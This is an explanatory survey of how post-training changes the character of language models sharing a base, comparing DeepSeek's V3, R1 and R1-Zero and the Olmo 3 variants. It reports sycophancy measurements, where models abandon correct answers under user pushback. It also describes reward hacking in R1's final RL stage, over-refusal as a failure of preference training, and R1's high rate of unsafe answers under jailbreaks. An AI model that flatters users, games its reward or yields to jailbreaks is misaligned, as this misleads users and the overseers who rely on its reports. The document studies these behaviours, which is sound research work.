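# Comparing AI models built on the same base to see what post-training does to character

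## What comparing models from one base can show

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Its developer first pretrains it on trillions of pieces of text, which produces a base model, and then post-trains that base on far less material so that it answers questions in a recognisable manner. Several companies and institutes publish their base models, and anyone with enough computing power can post-train them, so many models now share a base but behave differently. The shared base cannot by itself explain these differences, so comparing the models is one way to find out where a model's character comes from: its tone, its values, how readily it agrees or refuses, and how it argues.

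Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes a model. The 2023 paper *LIMA* argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which formats to use with people. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls that hypothesis wrong, although he also thinks the base matters a lot. He compares it to the chassis of a racing car, which a good team can keep all season while making the car much faster. Most of this debate is about ability, so it leaves open whether a model's habit of apologising or of taking the user's side comes from the base.

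### How an assistant is made

In pretraining, the developer adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well across a huge collection of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected "mid-training" data that already included instructions and worked reasoning. The resulting base model still does little more than complete text. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute post-trained from that base, answered in two sentences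 and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on prompts paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate. It also learns the chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

For preference training, the developer collects pairs of whole answers to the same prompt, and a human or an AI judge marks the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those judgements. The developer then trains the assistant to score well with that model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second model and trains the assistant to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Lecture 1*, Lambert lists the ways preference training can overshoot: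 long-windedness, refusing harmless requests, and sycophancy, which is yielding to a user's opinion or pushback without new evidence.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. A newer variety bases the reward on a rule that checks, for example, whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Developers use this variety heavily for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer.

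This order is usual but can vary, and some recipes skip stages. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, building the base took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

### Character as a measurement

Character here means a model's stable tendencies as they show in its outputs. Findings about it are only as reliable as the method used to measure it, and researchers use several. They give a model survey or personality questions and score the options it picks, though a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model. They count how many of a fixed set of requests it declines. They also count features of style. For example, *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) detects hedging with a list of 18 expressions such as "perhaps" and "it seems". Others let people vote,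 as on the Arena website, where visitors see two anonymous answers side by side and choose one.

Testing behaviour under pressure takes more setup. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) show a model a short moral story, for example about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They write the model's first verdict for it, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every model starts from the same place. Then the user objects, and they record how likely the model is to switch. As a control, they replace the objection with a neutral remark. This control is badly needed because a model may switch even when the user hasn't objected. At the end of the first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 switched with an average probability of 0.46 after the neutral remark.

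Whether post-training makes a model more sycophantic can depend on which test is used. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed SmolLM3, a small open model, through its training. Between the base and the end of SFT, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers under pushback fell from 65.9% to 53.4%, while the rate at which it agreed with opinions the user had stated rose from 71.4% to 91.8%. Both rates are published measures of sycophancy.

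Even a single number can mix two things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence suggesting a wrong option. They call the model's initial lead for its own answer $a$ over the suggested option $x$ the gap, and the amount of lead that the suggestion takes away the push:

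$$\text{gap} = \log p(a) - \log p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The answer can flip to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the initial gap. Post-training multiplied models' typical gap by between two and twenty, so the assistants flipped less often than their bases on these questions, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as much. Someone who counted only flips would have wrongly concluded that the assistants were more resistant to influence than their bases.

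### Four comparisons

Comparing published models built on the same base is similar to a natural experiment, a study in which circumstances outside the researcher's control decide who gets which treatment. In London in 1854, for example, two water companies supplied houses in the same streets, one from a sewage-fouled stretch of the Thames and the other from upstream, and John Snow counted the cholera deaths by company. With models, developers choose the post-training for their own purposes, and researchers compare the results afterwards. Models have the advantage that their starting points can be identical. However, the sample is usually far smaller than Snow's thousands of houses, often only two models, and this is a serious weakness.

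The simplest comparison is between a base model and the assistant trained from it. This shows the total change made by one post-training recipe, but not whether another recipe would have made the same change. It is also hard to give the two models comparable prompts, because the base model continues text while the assistant replies in a chat.

Comparing sibling models, two assistants made from one base by different post-training, avoids much of that trouble because both can hold a conversation. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026), a study of how post-training divides work among a model's layers, points out that a shared base rules out architecture as an explanation for the differences between siblings, but not data or training.

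Researchers can also compare a released model with a later modified version, such as DeepSeek's R1 with the version retrained by the company Perplexity. The shared starting point then already has a character of its own, and the difference between the two models comes from a single late change.

In a crossed design, researchers apply each of several recipes to each of several bases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two bases on two instruction datasets each, with three repetitions of every combination. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used three bases and five sequences of training methods. A crossed design is an ordinary controlled experiment because the researchers assign the treatment. It is also the only one of these designs that can show whether a recipe has the same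 effect on different bases.

### What subtraction removes

A simple model makes the difference between these designs exact. Write the score of one trained model on one test as a sum:

score = base effect + recipe effect + interaction + seed noise + measurement error

The base effect is what a base contributes regardless of the recipe, and the recipe effect is what a recipe contributes on any base. The interaction is what is specific to one pairing, as when a dataset softens the tone of one base but does nothing to another. Seed noise comes from chance in training. A random seed determines details such as the order of the examples, so repeating the training with a new seed gives a somewhat different model. Measurement error comes from the test, which has a finite set of questions, samples answers randomly, and relies on a judge who misreads some of them.

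Now take two siblings, both from base 1, with recipes P and Q. In symbols, with $B$ for base, $R$ for recipe and $I$ for interaction:

$$y_{1P} - y_{1Q} = (R_P - R_Q) + (I_{1P} - I_{1Q}) + \text{noise}$$

$B_1$ appeared in both scores, so it cancels. The interaction terms remain because they depend on both the base and the recipe, and data from base 1 alone can't separate them from the recipe effect. The result therefore holds only for base 1.

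The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out noise for now. The score is the percentage of correct answers that a model abandons under pushback.

| Invented scores | Recipe P | Recipe Q | P minus Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Base 2 | 44 | 40 | 4 |

Each base's average over the two recipes is its base effect: 40 for base 1 and 42 for base 2. On average P scores 12 points above Q, so the recipe effects are +6 and −6. The remainder is interaction, and it comes to 4 points in every cell:

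- base 1 with P: 40 + 6 + 4 = 50
- base 1 with Q: 40 − 6 − 4 = 30
- base 2 with P: 42 + 6 − 4 = 44
- base 2 with Q: 42 − 6 + 4 = 40

A researcher who had only the siblings from base 1 would report that P raises yielding by 20 points, but on base 2 P raises it by 4. Each figure is correct for its own base, and the average of 12 points is not accurate for either.

Suppose scores vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points (another invented figure). The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, about 4.2 points, so the smaller gap, 4 points on base 2, could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each recipe would reduce that standard deviation to about 1.9 points. Estimating the interaction means subtracting one difference from the other, which involves four models and, with single runs, raises the standard deviation to 6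 points.

The effect of instruction data can depend on the base model. In the experiment of Itzhak and colleagues, the choice of instruction data separated the models built on OLMo to some extent, but hardly separated those built on T5. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for the stability of reasoning scores, provides related evidence. It attributes large shares of the variation among models to the difficulty of individual questions and to interactions between system and task or question, and 0.6% to repeated runs. Those runs repeated the tests on finished models, so the 0.6% reflects measurement error and doesn't show how much results vary between training seeds.

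Some interactions between base and recipe appear only because of the scale used to measure them. A recipe that multiplies the odds of yielding by nine on every base would take a base that yields half the time to 90%, a rise of 40 points, and a base that already yields 90% of the time to 98.8%, a rise of less than 9. This looks like a strong interaction in percentage points, even though the recipe changes the odds by the same factor on both bases. Huang and Cai compare models question by question in log-odds for this reason.

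### What a clean comparison needs

The models being compared have to start from the same weights. A shared name is weak evidence that they do, since a developer may build its assistant from a checkpoint other than the base it published.

Prompts and chat format also have to match, which is difficult when one of the models is a base. Yang and colleagues gave their base models a plain question-and-answer prompt and the later stages a chat template. On a test of flattering personal advice, SmolLM3 went from 41.2% at the base to 76.6% after SFT, and the change of prompt may account for some of that jump. Yao and colleagues ran every model both with and without the chat template. The template neither created nor removed the behaviour they were studying, although part of the extra firmness of two assistants did depend on it. They left the OLMo-2 base out of their two-turn test because it stopped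 answering with a letter. The wording of a question can also favour the base or the assistant. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) removes the pronouns for both, because a sentence beginning "I believe the answer is" relies on a convention about who "I" and "you" are, and post-training installs this convention.

The third requirement is more than one training run, and comparisons of published models almost never meet it. Adding questions to a test reduces measurement error but not the variation between runs trained with different random seeds. Huang and Cai say that their error margins cover variation across questions, not across independent training runs. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated their training, some scores were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Published models are also selected from several candidates. Ettinger and colleagues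 ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, including four learning rates for SFT, before they chose a checkpoint, so the model they released may not be typical of its recipe.

### A recipe is a bundle

If all of that holds and two models from the same base still differ clearly, the difference comes from their post-training recipes. Zhang and colleagues define a recipe as the training algorithm, the data, the developer's choices in curating the data, and any output format conventions that come with the procedure. The order of the training stages also belongs on the list. Models that share a base but come from different developers usually differ in all of these at once, so comparing them can't show which one caused the difference. To find out, someone has to retrain the model with one part of the recipe changed and the rest held fixed.

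The name of a post-training stage is not enough to predict its effect. Yao and colleagues measured how often models drop a correct answer when the user replies that it doesn't seem right. In the Tülu 3 series, built on Llama 3.1 8B, the SFT model did this most often, and DPO lowered the rate. In the OLMo-2 series, the rate rose from the SFT model to the DPO model, and rose again in the final model. Both series come from the same institute and include a DPO stage, but their bases differ, and so do the models that entered that stage. Either difference could explain why the rate moved in opposite directions, as could the preference data.

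## DeepSeek's V3, R1-Zero and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek made three models from one base, DeepSeek-V3-Base. V3, a chat assistant, came out in December 2024, and two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, followed in January 2025. The base has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Because DeepSeek made all three models itself and reports where each started, they very probably share their initial weights.

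The comparison is unusual because R1-Zero had neither SFT nor preference training. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and for following a set format. Its manner must therefore come from the base model, the short prompt template used for every training question, habits that help a model reach correct answers, or chance.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) put every training question inside the same template of a few sentences. The template introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant, who "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. The reasoning goes inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The template gives no advice on how to reason, because the researchers wanted to see what would develop without it.

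The main reward was rule-based. Programs checked the answers, and in mathematics a correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that used the tags correctly. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models here because long training with them tends to produce reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that the reward model scores too highly.

The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and GRPO scores each answer against the rest of its group. If the rewards of the $G$ answers in a group have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, an answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

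$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward, leaving out the layout reward, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Later in training, the model might get 12 of the 16 right, in which case a correct answer has an advantage of only +0.58 and a wrong one has −1.73. If all 16 are right, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the question. Similarly, once every answer earns the layout reward, it raises each reward and the mean by the same amount, leaving the advantages unchanged.

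Training then changes the weights so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Raising the total means making answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The clip limits how much changing one answer's probability can raise the total. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and $\beta$, the weight of that penalty, was only 0.001. Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to the base.

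Each step used 32 questions and therefore 512 answers, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. None of the rewards was based on tone, politeness or choice of language. Training could spread a habit that was more common in the right answers to a question than in the wrong ones, but it gave no consistent push to a habit that was equally common in both.

The training raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised paper. The first version gave the final score as 71.0%. The same method had failed on smaller bases with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, whose answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. It succeeded on bases with 32, 230 and 671 billion. In the terms of the previous section, this is a large interaction between base and recipe.

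### R1-Zero's manner

As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer reasoning and reexamined its own reasoning more often. To track this, Guo and colleagues asked three people to list words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "however" and "check", and counted them in the model's output. The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

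In the best-known example, an intermediate version of the model was partway through an algebra problem with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and restarted the derivation. Guo and colleagues present this "aha moment" as a sign that RL can produce advanced problem-solving strategies by itself.

The word counts are weaker evidence, because longer answers contain more words of every kind and the list includes common words such as "but". At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and the average length jumped. The late surge in "wait" may therefore be partly due to longer answers.

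It's also unclear how much of the habit was new. Guo and colleagues say that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning (some web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models). In their account, the base model could already produce plausible attempts, and RL picked out the good ones. On this view, the base model rarely wrote "wait", and training made it common because it tended to accompany correct answers. To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, they repeated the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The result scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary assistant made from the same family. This suggests that the gain in ability doesn't require text from reasoning models in the pretraining data, but the scores don't show whether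 the same is true of the way the model writes.

Other features of R1-Zero's style had no obvious use. It mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, which Guo and colleagues trace to a base trained mostly on those two languages. Its reasoning was hard to read, and it then gave only the result, with no explanation. It tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person entirely. These habits are probably the closest in this comparison to the base's own style, since the rewards neither encouraged nor discouraged them.

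How readable R1-Zero's output is may depend on the task. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports testing both models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that a model should not be able to solve from memory. R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 15% (15.8% in the table of results). The testers saw little or no incoherence in R1-Zero's output, and they note that the puzzles resemble the mathematics and coding DeepSeek had trained it on. R1's additional training left the score almost unchanged but cut the output from about 11,000 tokens per puzzle to about 6,000.

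ARC Prize concludes that a model can learn accurate and legible reasoning without SFT wherever a program can check the answers. The test supports this for only one kind of puzzle. R1-Zero was not trained on writing or open questions, and it did poorly on them (scores below).

### The recipes for V3 and R1

DeepSeek trained V3 in the usual order, with SFT first and then RL. For questions without a checkable answer, it used V3 as its own judge. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes having V3 grade an answer several times and taking a vote over the verdicts. On RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two answers, voting over six verdicts raised V3's score from 87.0 to 89.6, slightly above the best Claude and GPT-4o models in the comparison.

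With R1, DeepSeek tried to keep R1-Zero's ability but change its manner. The training has four stages, the first of which is a "cold start", SFT on a few thousand examples. To make the examples, Guo and colleagues had R1-Zero answer a varied set of questions and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, another language model rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. V3 then tidied the reasoning and the final explanations, and translated any reasoning that was not in the language of the question.

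DeepSeek's researchers chose to have R1 reason in the first person. They say they did so mainly for product reasons, because users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like someone's thoughts. They also warn that such text may lead users to trust it more than they should, and that R1's vivid style mostly reflects their own design choices.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes a chain of reasoning that shows this style. The question is how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two of blue and half as many of white. R1 writes "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems", reaches the answer 3, and then checks it several more times. DeepSeek's training examples have the same voice, with openings such as "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". The paper warns that R1's human-like reasoning may owe a great deal to curated data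 of this sort. Someone who had seen only R1's output could easily think its hesitations emerged during RL.

After the cold start came a round of RL much like R1-Zero's, with one more reward to stop the mixing of languages:

$$\text{language reward} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

Guo and colleagues calculated this over the chain of reasoning and added it to the other rewards, so a chain of 200 words with 20 in the wrong language would earn 0.9. They tested the reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose language became steadily less consistent during RL without it. Adding the reward kept the language consistent, hardly changed the mathematics score, and made coding slightly worse. The test ties one trait of manner to one clearly defined reward by training with and without it, which is rare in comparisons of this kind.

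The third stage was SFT again, on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were correct solutions by the model from the second stage, filtered to remove those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself, and many came directly from V3's SFT data. For some of these tasks, V3 also wrote reasoning to go before the answer. DeepSeek instructed it to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone in that reasoning, and to pay close attention to who the user is and what they need but have not said.

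For this third stage, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on the new examples instead of continuing from the second stage's weights, a point that Marjanović and colleagues also stress. Anything R1 has from the first two stages, or from R1-Zero before them, therefore came through text that people and programs had already filtered.

The last stage was 1,700 steps of RL. It used rule-based rewards for correct reasoning throughout, but added general instructions and preference rewards only in the final 400 steps. The model that scored helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. The helpfulness reward applied only to the final answer, while a separate safety reward also covered the reasoning. Guo and colleagues stopped early because longer training led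 to reward hacking, with the helpfulness reward still rising while performance on programming contests fell.

### Which stage changed manner and which changed ability

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. Dev1 is the model after the cold start, Dev2 after the first RL stage, and Dev3 after the second SFT stage. IF-Eval checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, such as to use fewer than four sentences. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answers to open questions with another model's answers. The other three tests cover mathematics.

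| Score (%) | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 85.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 | 90.2 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 43.2 |

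Dev1 scores more than 23 points above R1-Zero on all three tests of instruction-following and chat, but 19 points below it on AIME. Reasoning RL then recovers 15 of those AIME points but does little for chat. AlpacaEval rises by about 6 points, Arena-Hard falls by about 4, and IF-Eval hardly changes. The last stage raises AlpacaEval by more than 25 points and Arena-Hard by almost 17, but AIME by less than 2. Broadly, RL on checkable problems changed which problems the models could solve, while a few thousand examples and a short period of training with preference rewards changed how they answered.

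This division is not clean, partly because the five columns don't track a single model through training. Dev1 and Dev3 each started from V3-Base, so the 19-point gap in mathematics between R1-Zero and Dev1 is not a loss that R1-Zero suffered by learning to converse. Dev1 never had R1-Zero's long RL, and Guo and colleagues attribute its weaker reasoning to the small number of cold-start examples. Only the steps from Dev1 to Dev2 and from Dev3 to R1 show what further training did to an existing model.

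Of these two steps, the one from Dev1 to Dev2 is easier to interpret because it consists of reasoning RL plus the language reward. The final stage combines 1,300 steps of reasoning alone with 400 that include preference rewards, and the table has no model from between the two phases. Preference rewards are the most likely cause of the jump in chat scores, but the stage also affected ability. Guo and colleagues call its gains in code and mathematics marginal, yet the model's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rose from 1,746 to 2,029.

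The chat scores may also overstate R1's quality. V3 judged the 66,000 pairs of answers using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, one of the tests in the table. So DeepSeek trained R1 towards an AI judge's preferences and then measured it with another AI judge given similar instructions. Human votes offer some reassurance, since R1 shared first place on the Arena website with models from OpenAI and Google a week after its release, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. But that ranking covers only the finished model, so it can't confirm which training stage made people like it.

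V3-Base, which had no post-training, scored 58.6% on IF-Eval, 12 points more than R1-Zero. If the two scores are comparable, RL on checkable tasks made the model worse at following instructions. A difference in how DeepSeek prompted the two models could explain part of the gap.

### V3 and R1 compared

R1 is the stronger model on most of the tests in that table, but the two models' responses to harmful requests are better evidence about character. Guo and colleagues wrote 1,120 harmful questions in Chinese and English and had GPT-4o label each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of the questions and R1 to 25.2%. The researchers then combined the questions with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's training.

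| Share of answers (%) | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

The largest difference in behaviour that DeepSeek reports between V3 and R1 is in how they respond to jailbreaks. Marjanović and colleagues likewise find that R1 is more likely than V3 to produce harmful information. Results also depend on how a tester reaches the model, as the last row shows. DeepSeek's own service checks conversations for risky words and sends suspicious ones to V3 for review. R1 seems to refuse almost everything through that service, but the weights are the same and the refusals come from the filter.

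Some of R1's unsafe text is in the reasoning and never reaches the final answer. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, V3 without the filter scored 67.0% for safety and R1 scored 35.0%. R1's score rose to 58.0% when the graders ignored its reasoning, so 23 of the 32 points between the models came from a kind of text that V3 doesn't write. Guo and colleagues add that many of R1's failures on this test were about copyright, such as supplying song lyrics. R1 was more restrained than V3 on the politically sensitive prompts in *R1dacted* (2025), which found that V3 censored them much less often, though the prompts were chosen because R1 censored them.

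*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful measurement of values. The researchers took 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots or advice columns and had GPT-4o write five different replies to each. People rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. A reply became a test item for a value, such as benevolence, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with people's scores for that value. The researchers then asked 44 models to rate the same replies. A model's score for a value is its average rating of that value's items minus its average rating overall.

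Han and colleagues noticed that reasoning models score higher on benevolence (care for the people around one) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). V3 and R1 fit the pattern, as do pairs of models from Anthropic and Google:

| Value | V3 → R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without → with thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.51 → 0.78 | 0.65 → 0.95 | 0.65 → 0.81 |
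| Universalism | 0.25 → 0.50 | 0.32 → 0.47 | 0.40 → 0.43 |
| Self-direction | 0.34 → 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.71 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| Security | 0.52 → 0.34 | 0.45 → 0.69 | 0.49 → 0.30 |

Self-direction, the value of thinking and acting independently, also rises in all three pairs, while security moves in different directions. Han and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning may gradually strengthen a model's ethical leanings.

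The Claude pair is the most informative because it is a single model with its thinking mode off and on. Its benevolence score rose by 0.30 with thinking on, though the weights were the same. That is about as large as the 0.27 difference between V3 and R1. R1's higher score could therefore come from writing out its reasoning before answering, rather than from training that changed its values. Testing R1 with its reasoning suppressed would help separate the two explanations.

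These scores measure the models' self-reported agreement with a piece of advice, which may not match how they behave when giving advice. The scores were also published without error margins. R1 scored slightly lower than V3 on all five of the test's personality traits, by 0.06 to 0.23 points on a six-point scale. Because neuroticism and agreeableness both dropped, this looks more like a habit of choosing lower ratings than a change of personality.

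R1-Zero would reveal more about the base model than V3 or R1 would, but it is not among the 44 models, and a search found no value or personality test of it elsewhere. Limited access may be one reason. ARC Prize noted in January 2025 that hardly any company was hosting R1-Zero, and few researchers can run a 671-billion-parameter model themselves.

### How far the three models are independent

Comparing models built on the same base works best when their post-training is independent, and V3's and R1's were far from independent. DeepSeek used V3 to edit R1's cold-start examples, supply much of its non-reasoning data, judge some of its reasoning, and choose the better response in the pairs used for its helpfulness reward. It also distilled reasoning from an R1 model into V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* measures the effect of such distillation on an older model, V2.5. That model's score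 on MATH-500 rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its answers roughly doubled in length, from 769 tokens to 1,510.

All this sharing should make V3 and R1 more alike than two separately designed assistants. If both have some trait, it may come from the base or from the text they shared. Differences between them are better evidence of what post-training does, because sharing would tend to shrink them. R1 was weaker than V3 under jailbreaks despite the sharing, so the effect of their different recipes could be larger than the gap suggests.

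R1-Zero doesn't have this problem, because programs calculated its rewards and V3 supplied none of its answers. But it was trained only on questions with checkable answers, so its poor results on open questions have at least two explanations. The base may have had little conversational manner to begin with, or 10,400 steps of training on mathematics, code and logic may have reduced it. The fall on IF-Eval points to the second explanation, but V3-Base has no AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard score to compare with R1-Zero's.

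The short template also complicates the comparison. It describes the model as an assistant who thinks before speaking, and a base model trained on many conversations with assistants may respond by imitating one. Guo and colleagues don't report a version of R1-Zero with a differently worded template, so we can't tell which of its habits depend on the template.

DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero only once at this scale, which is understandable because the run took about 101,000 GPU hours, at an estimated cost of $202,000. In a second run with a different random seed, a habit like the sudden increase in its use of "wait" could well appear at a different time or in a different form. Checking this requires cheaper models whose developers publish the intermediate versions, as the Allen Institute has done with the RL-only version of Olmo 3.

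## Olmo 3's chat, thinking and RL-only versions

The Allen Institute published the data for every stage of Olmo 3's training, the code, and many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. From the 7-billion-parameter base, it released a chat model called Instruct, a reasoning model called Think, and five models trained by RL alone, called RL-Zero. These resemble DeepSeek's V3, R1 and R1-Zero, but the Olmo models are small enough for outside researchers to run, and researchers can use the checkpoints to trace how each finished version developed from the base.

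### Three routes from one base

Ettinger and colleagues began making Think with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, each with a chain of reasoning before the answer. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, generated a large part of the mathematics and code, and DeepSeek's R1 answered the chat and safety prompts. Think therefore learned to reason through a conversation by imitating R1, whose first-person voice DeepSeek chose.

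The DPO stage used 200,000 prompts. For each one, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. The contrast within a pair is meant to teach more than the better answer does alone. Training a development version to imitate only the preferred answers lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The RL stage then used about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked mathematics, code and explicit instructions, and the larger Qwen model, with its reasoning turned off, graded open-ended chat from 0 to 1.

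Instruct starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base. Ettinger and colleagues trained that checkpoint on another 2.15 million examples, this time without reasoning, then applied DPO and RL with Instruct's own data. On an intermediate version, starting from Think's checkpoint raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8 but left the AlpacaEval chat score at about 27, and the answers showed no trace of the reasoning format. Because Instruct and Think share the first stage of post-training as well as a base, a trait they have in common could come from either.

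Instruct's manner reflects its developers' deliberate choices and taste as well as its training data. In preference data, the preferred answers tend to be longer than the rejected ones, so DPO teaches a model to be wordy. The developers limited the length difference in the chat pairs to 100 tokens. This lowered scores on mathematics tests somewhat, but in informal "vibe tests" the staff almost always preferred the shorter, more direct model. They carried two DPO candidates into RL, one with the best scores and one that had done better in the vibe test, and used both scores and impressions to choose the final model.

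The RL-Zero models start from the base, with no SFT or DPO. One was trained on mathematics, one on code, one on following precise instructions, one on general chat, and one on a mixture of all four. The prompts were plain because the base had been trained on little special formatting, and plain prompts worked much better than the usual reasoning tags.

Ettinger and colleagues also ran RL-Zero training on two early bases with different mid-training data, and the result bears on R1-Zero's habit of rechecking its work. The base that had seen too little reasoning data never began to give longer answers, and it did not learn to backtrack or verify them. In this case, at least, RL could not produce the habit without enough reasoning text in the base's training. DeepSeek has not released its pretraining data, so nobody outside the company can run the same check on R1-Zero.

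### One trial, step by step

Huang and Cai ran their moral stories test on all these models and many intermediate checkpoints, using 240 short first-person accounts. For each account, they planted the verdict "FINAL: wrong" in one run and "FINAL: acceptable" in another, so the planted verdict was only sometimes correct.

In some runs, the user then states an opinion, such as "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was acceptable". In others, the user challenges the model without naming a verdict, with messages ranging from "Are you sure?" to "You are so stupid". In control runs, the user says only that they have been looking at the question again this evening. Finally, the user asks for a verdict in the same format, and the researchers read the model's probabilities for the two possible words, scaled to add up to one.

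The table gives invented probabilities that the second verdict is "wrong", for one account and one model.

| Planted verdict | Neutral remark | User says "wrong" | User says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Acceptable | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

A flip is a second verdict that differs from the planted one. Capitulation is the extra flipping that an opposing opinion causes, beyond what happens after the neutral remark. Huang and Cai average it over the two planted verdicts $r$:

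$$S_{\text{op}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r, \text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r, \text{neutral})\big]$$

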